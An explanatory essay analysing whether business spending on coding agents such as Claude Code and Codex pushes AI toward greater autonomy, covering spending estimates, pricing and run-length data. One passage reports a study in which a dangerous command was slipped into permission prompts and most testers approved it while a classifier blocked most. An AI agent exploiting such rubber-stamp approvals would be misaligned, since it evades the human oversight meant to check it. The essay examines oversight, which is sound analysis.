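# Enterprise Spending on Coding Agents as a Driver of AI Autonomy

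## The argument and the tools it concerns

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a software task by repeatedly reading files, editing code, and running commands and tests. Businesses spend large sums on these agents, and people who follow the industry disagree about how that spending affects AI development as a whole. Some expect business customers to slow it. They reason that companies answer to auditors, courts and their own customers, so they should prefer limited, predictable systems, and developers who want their money should build those. Others reply that spending on coding agents already pays for AI that works with little supervision, in the field closest to AI research, and that caution in banks or hospitals therefore doesn't slow the technology as a whole.

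The disagreement turns on autonomy: how much work an agent does, and how consequential its actions are, between one human decision and the next.

### From a bug report to a proposed change

Suppose a customer reports that the export button in a company's web application does nothing. An engineer pastes the report into a coding agent and asks for a fix. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, describes a loop in which the agent gathers context, acts, and verifies the result. Here, the agent might first run the project's test suite (small programs that check whether the software behaves as intended) and read the error messages. It then finds and reads the files that handle exporting, edits the faulty lines, and runs the tests again. If a test still fails, the agent uses the new error message in its next attempt. Once the tests pass, it stops and returns the code change,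 often as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can read and reject before it becomes part of the product.

A language model on its own can only produce text. The program around it, which engineers call a harness, lets it open files and run commands, and feeds each result back to it. Fixing a reported bug is a standard test for these systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that in the benchmark SWE-bench, a model gets a real codebase and a real bug report and must write a change that passes the project's own tests. Scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years.

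A person can enter this process at several points. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before every file edit and every command. In plan mode, it investigates and proposes a course of action without changing the source files. A looser setting allows file edits without approval but asks before most other commands. In auto mode, a second program, called a classifier, reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones, so routine steps don't need a person's approval. The engineer can still watch and interrupt, or leave and review the pull request later. An unattended run is a stretch of work during which no person approves or watches the individual steps.

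Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for a single action, but reject 39% of plans. The company also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells the product. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, so engineers guarding a live system may well do better. But users approve single actions so routinely that each approval is barely a decision, and counting these approvals as human control overstates how closely agents are supervised.

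The stakes also vary from step to step. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a bad edit is easy to undo. Actions on a remote database or a live service can't be undone this way.

### Four levels of assistance

Software help for programmers has come in roughly four forms, and they differ in who does what between decisions.

Code completion software suggests the next few lines as a person types. Interconnects' *Coding as the epicenter of AI progress*, a newsletter article by an AI researcher, dates the completion of whole functions to about 2021, with the original GitHub Copilot. With chat, starting with ChatGPT in 2022, the person describes a problem and copies the resulting code into place. A supervised agent works on the files directly while someone approves or watches its steps. Claude Code, which Anthropic released as a research preview in February 2025, began mainly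 as a supervised agent.

An unattended agent gets a task and returns a finished code change. According to longform.social, GitHub announced a background coding agent on May 19, 2025, and OpenAI launched its Codex app, for directing several agents at once, on February 2, 2026. Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, at first depended on other companies' models. *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper* reports that Cursor's maker, Anysphere, started building its own models during 2025. In July 2026, Perrone (2026) wrote in *AI Coding Tools* that the products now competed on autonomy instead of autocomplete.

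The last two forms are ways of using a tool more than kinds of tool, because the same copy of Claude Code can prompt the user to approve every command in one session and run unsupervised in the next.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives a finer scale, which sorts agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Completion and chat are at the operator level, where the user directs the work and the software helps on request. Auto mode is close to the approver level, where the agent involves the user only in specified risky situations. At the observer level, the user can only monitor the agent.

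Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. By that definition, a program that does sums in the background all day, with a calculator as its only tool, is highly autonomous. Such a program hardly matters to the question of what business spending buys, so the definition should also cover the consequences of an agent's actions. More important here, they treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a developer can take a very capable model and make it consult its user before each step. The brake claim depends on this separation, because cautious buyers can ask for a capable model with less autonomy only if developers can build one.

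In early 2026, people mostly used coding agents with modest autonomy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped. The 99.9th-percentile stretch grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, and had moved from approving each action to watching the agent work. These figures cover one company's product, at a time when it still asked for approval by default.

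### The claim that business buyers act as a brake

The brake claim is that cautious business buyers slow the development of autonomous AI by preferring limited, auditable systems. It rests on ordinary commercial reasoning. A firm that lets software act on customers' accounts has to compensate customers for the software's mistakes, explain them to an auditor, and accept the damage to its reputation, so a system that does less but rarely fails can be the better purchase. If enough buyers think so, developers will focus on reliability and control because those bring in the revenue.

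Much of the argument comes from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They had listed about 50 applications that predict people's behavior to make decisions about them, such as estimates of criminal or insurance risk, and most still used decades-old statistical methods. They think safety is a major reason, because complex models fail in ways that testing does not reveal. For example, a sepsis-detection tool from the software company Epic looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals.

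Self-driving cars are their main example of the market rewarding care. Waymo deployed cautiously and leads the field. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety caused much of this, and they expect the same elsewhere: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." The example supports the brake claim a little less than it appears to, because a regulator took Cruise's license away, and nobody licenses coding agents that way.

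Developers have also made a version of the claim. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that putting safety first has assured corporate buyers that the company's models are less risky than competitors'. Buyers have also begun to set internal rules based on how autonomous an agent is. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues and requires more rigorous controls at each higher level.

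Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organizations are slow to put AI to use, and that this would hold even if progress in the underlying methods sped up arbitrarily. They do not quite assert the brake claim, which also requires that developers build what cautious customers want, so that slow adoption leads to slow development. They also concede that a human who must approve every action either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe competitor. They put their hopes in auditing and monitoring, which are compatible with long unattended runs.

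In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers but left it optional for Enterprise customers so that their administrators could review the change. The current guide lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in newer versions, with no exception for Enterprise. Administrators can still switch it off, but in this small test, buyer caution otherwise only delayed the change.

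### The opposing argument in six links

The opposing argument is a reconstruction from claims that different people have made separately. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic describes a progression from chatbots to coding agents to autonomous agents, with AI that builds its own successors as the likely next step. *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, imagines a leading company that focuses on AIs that can speed up AI research. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, says that developers make their systems act on their own because it makes business sense and users want it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers Narayanan and Kapoor more directly by denying that advanced AI will spread slowly. The chain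 of reasoning below is compatible with slow adoption nearly everywhere, provided that software is an exception.

1. Firms spend heavily on coding agents. Menlo Ventures (2026), in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, puts coding at $34.0 billion of a $77.3 billion market for business AI applications. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. The link would fail if such totals turned out to be badly inflated, or if firms cut back sharply once they had seen the bills.

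2. More autonomy earns the developer more. Many customers pay by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes, and an agent that works for an hour gets through far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. But revenue is not profit. If long runs cost nearly as much to serve as they bring in, or if customers on a fixed monthly fee account for most of them, a developer gains little by encouraging them. Buyers might also find that mistakes made overnight cost more than the engineer's time they saved.

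3. The money pays for more capable models. This is partly a question about what would happen without it, because investors might fund the same models anyway. In *Comments on AI 2027*, an online discussion of the scenario, one participant argues that if highly capable coding AI came a year late, in 2028, funding could run short and push human-level AI into the mid-2030s. Another doubts that the cliff is so steep. Customers also compete with researchers for compute, the computing capacity that both need. MBI Deep Dives' *Frontier AI's Economic Engine*, an investor newsletter, notes that each hour of a chip's time can go to internal research or to paying customers, but not to both. If serving customers crowded out research, commercial success could even slow the next model.

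4. The capability it pays for is autonomous work on code. Use is certainly concentrated there: in Anthropic's data from early 2026, software engineering made up nearly half of all the actions that agents took through its public interface for developers, and no other field exceeded a few percent. Where customers use a model is weaker evidence about where its developer invests. The link would break if coding revenue went mainly into other abilities, or into agents that do better work while still checking with a person at every turn.

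5. Skill at coding carries over to AI research. Much of that research consists of writing and running code, and Anthropic reports that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. It also reports a large remaining gap in judgment about which goals to pursue. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, see a similar limit in ordinary software work, where AI compresses the execution but deciding what to build and delivering it resist automation. If agents kept improving at commercial tasks while research went no faster, this link would be gone.

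6. So caution elsewhere does not slow the whole. Suppose that everything above holds. Development then has a large source of money in software work, whatever banks and hospitals decide about using AI on accounts and patients. It does not follow that development would go no faster if they bought as freely as software teams do. For that, their extra money would have to make little difference, perhaps because the supply of chips or electricity already sets the pace. The conclusion would also fail if cautious firms turned out to supply much of the coding revenue and used that weight to change the product for everyone, or if a serious accident in one sector brought rules that bound all of them.

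## How much businesses spend on coding agents

The most widely quoted estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, the venture capital firm behind the coding figure in the first link above. Its November 2026 report puts business spending on using AI, as opposed to developing it, at $176.8 billion, up from $33 billion in 2025. That total includes $77.3 billion for applications, meaning finished products rather than raw access to a model. Coding is the largest application category at $34.0 billion, followed by chatbots and assistants for employees at $25.0 billion. All other categories, from healthcare to marketing, make up the remaining $18 billion.

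Enterprise spending on coding products grew 7.7-fold in a year, and most of the increase went to two products. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex together account for $24.0 billion, or 70% of the market, up from about $1 billion a year before. Spending on other companies' coding products grew 2.9-fold to $10.1 billion, but their share of the market fell from more than three quarters to under a third. Cursor, Cognition and Factory lead this group, which also includes app builders such as Lovable that turn a written description into a working application.

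Even if Menlo's estimates were off by a factor of two, the market would still have multiplied in a year, which is enough to support the claim that firms spend heavily on coding agents. Such errors matter more when people use the same figures to estimate how much each AI developer earns or how much of the AI business depends on code.

### How Menlo made the estimate

The polling company Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 decision-makers at US companies between September 8 and 26, 2026, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), an article for a Chinese business newspaper. Together they control more than $4 billion of AI spending (SaaStr, *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year*, 2026). Menlo combined their answers with a bottom-up model of the market, which usually means estimating sales of each product and adding them up.

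The respondents' $4 billion is a little over 2% of Menlo's total. Most of the total must therefore come from the model, and a wrong assumption there would distort it more than an unlucky sample would. 岳 describes the total as worldwide spending, while Rojas writes about spending "in the country", so it is also unclear which buyers it covers. If it is worldwide, Menlo has applied the answers of American managers to firms elsewhere, which may buy quite differently.

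Menlo Ventures also revises its estimates. Its previous edition put total spending in 2025 at $37 billion, and the new edition puts it at $33 billion. Using the old figure, spending grew 4.8-fold instead of the reported 5.4-fold. The coding estimate for 2025 rose. SaaStr's *So why are we talking so much about Cursor, Claude Code, etc?* cites $4.0 billion from the earlier edition, while the new growth rate implies about $4.4 billion. Revisions of around 10% are small compared with this growth, but they suggest that the estimates are not precise to the decimal place.

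Menlo also has money at stake. It holds about 1.5% of Anthropic, worth more than $20 billion, according to a Reuters report cited in *Menlo-Anteil an Anthropic ist laut Reuters 20 Mrd. Dollar wert* (Seyfferth, 2026). In June the firm raised the largest sum in its history, largely because of that investment, according to *Menlo Ventures $3bn fund* (Dina, 2026). Menlo discloses the investment, but it published its report eight days after Anthropic publicly filed to sell shares, when evidence that Anthropic led a huge market was worth a good deal to the firm. It is therefore worth looking for confirmation from sources with less to gain.

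### Payment records and other surveys

Ramp issues company payment cards, so it can see what its customers buy. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that, in Ramp's data, Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time in April 2026. This fits Menlo's account of Anthropic's rise. But a firm with one cheap subscription counts the same in this measure as one with a bill in the millions.

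Zip sells software that companies use to approve and track purchases. The Information's *New Data Show Anthropic, OpenAI and Other Upstarts Are Eating into Software* reports that AI suppliers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor and Sierra made up 8% of the spending in Zip's data, which is a large share of real purchases for such young companies. But Sierra sells customer service agents, and OpenAI and Anthropic sell much besides coding products, so the 8% doesn't show how much was spent on coding. Neither Ramp's customers nor Zip's are a random sample of businesses.

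Surveys disagree about which developer is ahead. Menlo gives Anthropic 55% of what companies spend on APIs, the interfaces through which their own programs call a model, with 31% for OpenAI and 9% for Google. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from a16z, another venture capital firm, gives OpenAI about 56% of spending among the large companies it surveyed. Timing explains part of the gap, because a16z's respondents were still looking ahead to 2026 and expected OpenAI's share to fall. A March 2026 survey by Enterprise Technology Research, which measured use rather than spending, found a narrower difference. It found that 56% of firms used OpenAI's models and planned to continue, against 48% for Anthropic's, according to figures reproduced in SaaStr's *Who's winning enterprise AI now?* The split between developers is the least reliable part of Menlo's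 report, and the part in which the firm has the most direct interest.

Coding's place among the uses of AI is much less disputed. a16z's *Where enterprises are actually adopting AI* calls it the dominant use by nearly an order of magnitude. Menlo's figures show a similar ratio, excluding general chatbots. Businesses spend $2.7 billion on coding, more than twelve times what they spend on customer service software.

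The buyers are a fairly narrow group. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey from August (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that about two in ten organizations were rolling out coding agents at scale, rising to 31% among those with annual revenue above $1 billion. Spending is growing faster than the number of paying organizations, according to THE Journal's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth, Report Finds* (2026). In Menlo's survey, companies spent on average about 2.5 times what they had planned for AI, while the median company spent 1.2 times its plan. The gap means that a few heavy users pull up the total. If those firms changed their minds, it would affect the market more than cautious decisions by many smaller buyers.

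### What Anthropic's customers pay

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US securities regulator on October 26 and amended it a week later. A company that misleads investors in such a document faces legal liability, so its figures deserve more trust than a survey's. But the accounts divide revenue into metered use and subscriptions, both of which include coding, so they don't show the size of the coding business.

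Spending by individual users is the closest thing to a direct comparison. In the third quarter of 2026, people on the Claude Enterprise plan who did not use Claude Code averaged less than $75 a month. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) calls them the plan's non-coding users. The top 5% of Claude Code users on the same plan spent about 20 times as much, according to 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, a Chinese article on the prospectus. That comes to just under $1,500 a month.

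The summary above the same article shortens this comparison to a claim that business users of Claude Code spend 20 times as much as ordinary users, which is wrong. The comparison is between the heaviest coders and the average non-coder, so a typical Claude Code user could spend only two times as much as a non-coder, or ten. It does show how much a small group can matter, since the top five of every hundred Claude Code users together spend about as much as a hundred colleagues who don't code.

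Spending is similarly uneven across customers. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, takes the figures in its profile *Anthropic* from the amended prospectus. In the year to September 30, more than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000. Together they paid $26.1 billion, an average of about $2.2 million each, which made up 74% of revenue. The rest came from about 40 million smaller customers.

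Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8.3 billion, although none of them exceeded 10%. Their share has been falling and was 21% in the third quarter. These five are evidently not just the cloud companies that resell Anthropic's models. About 48% of Anthropic's sales went through Amazon, Google and Microsoft in the first half of the year, so at least one of them would have exceeded 10% if Anthropic had counted resellers as customers.

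Five buyers that provide a quarter of the revenue could have real influence over what Anthropic builds. Whether they would ask for more autonomy or less depends on who they are. If some of them sell coding products, part of the money they spend comes from their own business customers, and including both payments in a market total would count that money twice.

### Figures for the individual tools

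The most recent public figure for Claude Code alone appears to date from February 2026, when its run-rate revenue passed $2.5 billion, according to an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Menlo's later estimate of $24.0 billion combines Claude Code with Codex. Rojas describes one company's product as taking the majority of the $34.0 billion market, which would put Claude Code above $17 billion and Codex below $7 billion. He gives no separate figures, so this split is rough. It would require Claude Code to have grown nearly sevenfold in seven months, which is fast but not implausible, since Anthropic's total run-rate revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $80 billion at the end of October 2026.

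Cursor reached a run-rate of $2.7 billion by the middle of 2026, about 14 times the level of a year earlier. Some investors expected it to pass $7 billion by the end of the year, according to 鲍 in *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company on August 14, and Cursor (2026) says that it now works with SpaceX on training models, including Grok 4.6. This makes Cursor harder to classify under Menlo's division between AI developers and everyone else. Counting Cursor's $2.7 billion toward the developers would raise their share of the coding market from 70% to nearly 80%.

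Menlo's figures allow only an indirect estimate of spending on GitHub Copilot. The firm attributes 96% of the coding market to companies founded around AI, which leaves about $1.4 billion for established software companies. That remainder presumably includes Copilot, since Microsoft owns it. If so, businesses spend at most $1.4 billion on Copilot by Menlo's figures, a small share of the market for one of the earliest products in the field.

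### Why revenue figures don't add up to spending

Dubach (2026), in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, compared published estimates of business AI revenue and found that they ranged from Menlo's $37 billion for 2025 to the research firm Gartner's $1.478 trillion, a spread of roughly 40 to 1. Much of the gap comes from different definitions. Dubach notes that Menlo asked American buyers which budget items they classed as generative AI, while Gartner's figure covers the whole AI market. Dubach's own estimate is $63.2–72.5 billion worldwide, based only on regulatory filings and dollar amounts disclosed by executives, with each dollar counted once.

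Run-rate revenue is a company's recent revenue, usually from one month, scaled up to a full year. If the company is growing fast, the run-rate is far higher than the revenue it earned over the past year. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run-rate of $9 billion but earned $4.6 billion that year.

The measure also fluctuates from month to month. In *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, published in mid-October 2026, Blodget (2026) calculated from press reports that the company's monthly revenue had barely grown between July and September. Four weeks later, in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, Ehsan (2026) reported a one-month surge and the company's warning that growth might slow sharply. Both articles could be right about the months they covered.

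Menlo's totals have the same problem. 岳 describes the $176.8 billion as an annualized rate reached in September 2026, whereas SaaStr writes that businesses will spend that amount in 2026. Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how far apart an annualized rate and a year's actual total can be. The company's revenue was about $35 billion in the twelve months to September, but its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion. If coding spending grew similarly, businesses spent roughly $18 billion on coding products over those twelve months, and $34.0 billion is the annualized rate they had reached by the end.

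**Gross and net booking.** Suppose a company buys $100 of Claude use through Amazon's cloud, and Amazon keeps $16 as its fee. Anthropic can report $100 of revenue and $16 of costs (gross booking) or $84 of revenue (net booking). Its profit is the same either way. Anthropic books gross and counts partners' fees as sales and marketing costs, so a developer that books net will report less revenue than Anthropic even if its customers pay the same amount. The $16 fee is based on a 华尔街见闻 headline, according to which partners take 16 cents of each dollar. If that rate applies only to cloud sales, net booking would have lowered Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 by about $1.3 billion, or 8%.

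The gross figure is the right measure of what buyers spend, since the buyer paid $100. Adding Amazon's $16 to it would count that money twice.

Spending can also be double counted when the same money passes through several companies that each report it as revenue. Suppose a bank pays $100 for its programmers to use Cursor, Cursor spends $60 of this on Anthropic's models through Amazon, and Amazon keeps 16% of the $60, or $9.60.

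| Company | Revenue it reports | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | $100.00 | $40.00 |
| Anthropic (gross booking) | $60.00 | $50.40 |
| Amazon (its fee) | $9.60 | $9.60 |
| Total | $169.60 | $100.00 |

The revenues add up to $169.60, although the bank spent only $100. The right total is what the final buyer paid, which equals the sum of what each company kept after paying its suppliers.

Cursor's actual gross margin was at times negative, 鲍 reports, meaning that the company spent more on delivering its service than customers paid. If Cursor in the example had paid Anthropic $110, the bank's $100 would have produced $210 of revenue at the two companies, and Cursor's investors would have supplied the other $10. One employee put Cursor's early share of Anthropic's revenue at 40 to 50%. By that estimate, adding the two companies' sales at the time would have counted nearly half of Anthropic's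 revenue twice. The overlap must be smaller now, since Anthropic's five largest customers together supply only a quarter of its revenue and Cursor has built its own models.

### What share of the spending is coding

Menlo's figure of $34.0 billion is 44% of what businesses spend on AI applications and 19% of their total spending on using AI. The 19% share is a better measure of how much the AI business depends on code, because AI developers also earn a great deal from selling access to their models directly.

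Double counting hardly changes coding's share of the total. If Menlo counted all of the $10.1 billion that buyers pay Cursor and similar companies a second time, as payments for models, the true total would be $166.7 billion and coding's share would be 20%. Some of the $34.0 billion spent on coding goes to code completion and app builders rather than agents. Claude Code and Codex alone account for 14% of the total.

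The $34.0 billion figure also has a probably larger error in the other direction, because it covers only products sold for coding. It leaves out spending by programmers who use a general chatbot and by firms that build their own coding agents on an AI developer's API. Much of the agent activity on Anthropic's API is software engineering, so the omitted spending is unlikely to be small, although that activity is measured in actions rather than dollars and other developers' customers may differ.

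| What one counts as coding | Yearly rate | Share of $176.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and Codex | $24.0 billion | 14% |
| All products sold for coding | $34.0 billion | 19% |
| The same, plus half of all spending outside applications | $83.8 billion | 47% |

For coding to make up about half of business spending on AI, half of the $99.5 billion spent outside applications would have to go to coding, as the last row assumes. No published figure supports that assumption. If Menlo's estimates are roughly right, about a fifth of business spending on AI can safely be counted as coding. No payment record or company filing yet separates coding from other spending well enough to test those estimates.

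## Why unattended work earns more than assisted work

A software company that charges a fixed fee per user earns the same from someone who opens the program once a month as from someone who uses it all day. For most software this hardly matters, because an extra hour of use costs the seller almost nothing. But every token that a language model reads or writes takes up time on expensive chips. Under a fixed fee, an agent that works through the night adds to its developer's costs but not to its revenue. Under metered pricing, where the customer pays for the tokens used, the developer profits from that work as long as the price exceeds the cost of serving the tokens.

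Anthropic sells Claude Code both by the seat and by the token. According to its cost guide, each seat on the Team and Enterprise plans includes a usage allowance with five-hour and weekly limits. An engineer who hits a limit has to wait, unless the company has turned on usage credits, which charge for work beyond the allowance. Firms that reach Claude through Anthropic's developer console or a cloud provider pay for every token from the start. Anthropic's guide for Enterprise administrators, however, describes that plan as usage-based, with a charge per seat. *A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer* (Rojas, 2026) puts the seat fee at $20, so on those terms a heavy user's bill is almost entirely for tokens.

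### How approvals limit the bill

A metered bill is the product of four terms:

monthly spending = agents running at once × hours each runs in the month × tokens per hour × price per token

When a person must approve every step, their attention limits how much time agents can spend working. Suppose an agent works for 15 seconds between requests for permission, and its user takes 15 seconds to read and answer each one. The agent then runs for only 30 minutes in every hour. A second agent can work while the user answers the first, for a total of one hour of agent time per hour of attention. A third would add no agent time, because the user is already answering requests full time. More generally, if an agent works for *a* seconds between decisions and each decision takes *r* seconds, an hour spent on decisions allows at most *a*/*r* hours of agent time, however many agents the user starts.

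Suppose the agent works alone for 30 minutes and the user spends five minutes reviewing the result. The ratio of agent time to user time rises from 1 to 6. The agent can also keep working after the user has gone home, until it finishes its tasks.

The two engineers in the table each spend two hours a day on decisions, 18 days a month. One approves every step a single agent takes, so it runs for two hours a day. The other reviews 24 finished half-hour runs a day from three agents.

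| | Approves every step | Reviews finished runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at once | 1 | 3 |
| Hours each runs in the month | 36 | 72 |
| Tokens per hour | 5 million | 5 million |
| Price per million tokens | $1.30 | $1.30 |
| Monthly spending | $234 | $1,404 |

The token rate and the price are illustrative. Real prices vary by model and type of token. According to Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions*, output costs roughly five times as much as input, and the model rereads recent text at a lower, cached rate. With the table's values, the first engineer's day costs $13, which is Anthropic's published average for an active day at enterprise customers. The monthly total of $234 also falls within its published range of $150–250.

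The second engineer's bill is close to what the top 5% of Claude Code users on the Enterprise plan spend, which is just under $1,500 a month. Those users may well run several agents in the background, but they could also spend that much by closely supervising more expensive models. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking these costs, estimates that running five agents at once could cost $50–65 a day. CloudZero treats the $13 average as the cost of one agent, but that average already includes people who run several.

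In practice, the other two terms change as well. Claude Code sends the whole conversation with every request, so an agent that has worked for hours uses more tokens per step than one that has just started. A scheduled task sends that conversation again each time it runs, even if nobody has used the session since the last run. Anthropic estimates that teams of agents use about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when the agents plan before acting.

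However, slow approval can make each step of supervised work more expensive for metered customers. The cheaper rate for rereading text lapses after five minutes by default, and if an agent waits longer than that for its user, the next request processes the whole conversation from scratch.

### What the published averages show

An earlier version of Anthropic's cost guide, *Manage costs effectively*, gave an average daily cost of $6 per developer and a monthly cost of about $50–60. Anthropic raised the daily figure to $13 on April 15, 2026, and a spokesperson told reporters that prices and the product hadn't changed and that the new number reflected actual use. Rojas describes the $6 figure as only weeks old at the time. But the earlier guide's monthly figure is for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, so the increase probably built up over many months.

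Rojas attributes the rise to longer sessions and more automation. That may be right, but the averages can't separate these causes from a shift to more expensive models. Dividing the monthly figures by the daily ones gives 8 to 10 days of use a month in the old guide and 12 to 19 in the new one. If Anthropic counted days the same way both times, part of the extra spending also came from people using the agent on more days, not from greater autonomy.

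### How long users let agents work

Direct measurements of autonomy come mostly from Anthropic. Claude Code's longest runs nearly doubled in length by January 2026, but they make up only about one turn in a thousand. Anthropic found that turn length stayed about the same at nearly every percentile below the 99th, with the median staying between 40 and 55 seconds. After mid-January, even the longest runs became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this happened because the user base doubled within weeks and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

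The longest runs grew smoothly in length, without jumps when new models came out. If capability alone had set their length, each release should have produced a jump. Anthropic therefore thinks that users' growing trust in the agent and improvements to the product also contributed. This is fairly good evidence that people chose longer runs, though only a small minority did.

The approval data support the same reading. The experienced users who approved everything automatically had changed a setting to do so. Experienced users may do this more often partly because people who dislike delegating probably don't stay for 750 sessions. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Less supervision coincided with better results in this group, although these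 users work for the seller.

On Anthropic's API, people had some involvement in 87% of agent actions in very simple tasks but only 67% of those in complex tasks. Both figures are upper limits because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Long tasks have too many steps for anyone to approve each one, and they also use the most tokens, so the model's developer earns the most from the tasks that people supervise least.

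Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out those plans. Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average, and occasionally more than 100. For novices, it took about five actions and wrote 600 words per prompt, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for experts. Under metered pricing, users who understand their problem better therefore bring in more revenue per prompt.

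Anthropic's studies of run length and decisions both cover only interactive sessions, in which a person is at least nominally present. Anthropic concedes that the non-interactive use it left out of the second study is "a substantial share of activity". Most unattended runs are likely to be in that excluded use, so the published figures probably understate how much work agents do alone, and nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

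### What the models could do if left alone

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. It has agents attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people on most of the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

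By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

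METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length, called the time horizon, doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. A reanalysis of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that the doubling time barely depends on choices such as using estimated times, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the same margin applies to the new tasks, a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

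These time horizons measure how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent runs. METR notes that agents typically finish several times faster than people when they succeed. Anthropic compared Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours with Claude Code's longest runs, then about 42 minutes, and concluded that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, though it warned that the two numbers aren't directly comparable. At five times human speed, a five-hour task takes an hour, so the longest runs were not far below what the model could manage. The ordinary turn, at 45 seconds, is far below that, but this may be because most people's requests are short.

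A buyer also needs an agent to succeed more than half the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style projections with internal data from OpenAI and Google. Naam estimates, according to Faisal, that models complete 80% of tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment. The projections were 33 to 41 times higher. Those ratios are rough because Naam extrapolated the projections from a different index of AI capability, and research tasks are probably harder than a typical bug fix. Still, an engineer who hands over a day's work at these success rates should expect much of it to be unusable.

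So METR's horizons show that longer unattended runs have become possible. They say little about whether customers want them.

### Agents' share of token traffic

Menlo Ventures reports that agents now account for 80% of all tokens on OpenRouter, a platform through which developers can use hundreds of models. That is 130.9 trillion tokens a week, about seven times as many as people generate directly, and roughly a tenth of the traffic falls in neither group. Agent traffic tripled in the week after Opus 4.5 came out and overtook human traffic in early February 2026. It has since grown 37-fold, while human traffic has grown fivefold. Menlo has a stake in both OpenRouter and Anthropic.

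Agent use on OpenRouter jumped after a model release, whereas run length in Anthropic's data did not. Perhaps better models quickly persuade customers to give agents more tasks, while trust in longer runs grows slowly. The growth reflects real demand, because people chose to start those agents and most presumably paid for the tokens. The data show customers choosing agents over chat, but not whether they leave the agents unattended, since an agent whose user approves every command also counts. The data also include agents that don't write code.

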